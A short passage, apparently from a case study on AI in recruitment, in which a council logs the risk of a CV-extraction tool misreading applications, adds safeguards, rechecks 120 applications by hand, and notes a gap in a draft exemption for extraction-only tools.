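In the next "what if" session, the team adds a row to the risk register: "What if the tool reads something different from what the applicant wrote?" It rates the risk as high severity and very likely, since it has already happened. As a new safeguard, applicants see the extracted text and can correct it before they submit, and the library switches to a single-column template. Recruiters reread the 120 old applications by hand. Most of the jobs are no longer open, so the council offers the suitable applicants an interview for the next comparable vacancy.

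The row also matters for simpler products. The Commission's draft exempts tools that only extract information from CVs and organise it in a searchable database, on the ground that they do not materially affect who is selected. If such a tool scrambled the library's template, a recruiter searching the database for forklift drivers might never find the applicant, even though the tool had not scored anyone.
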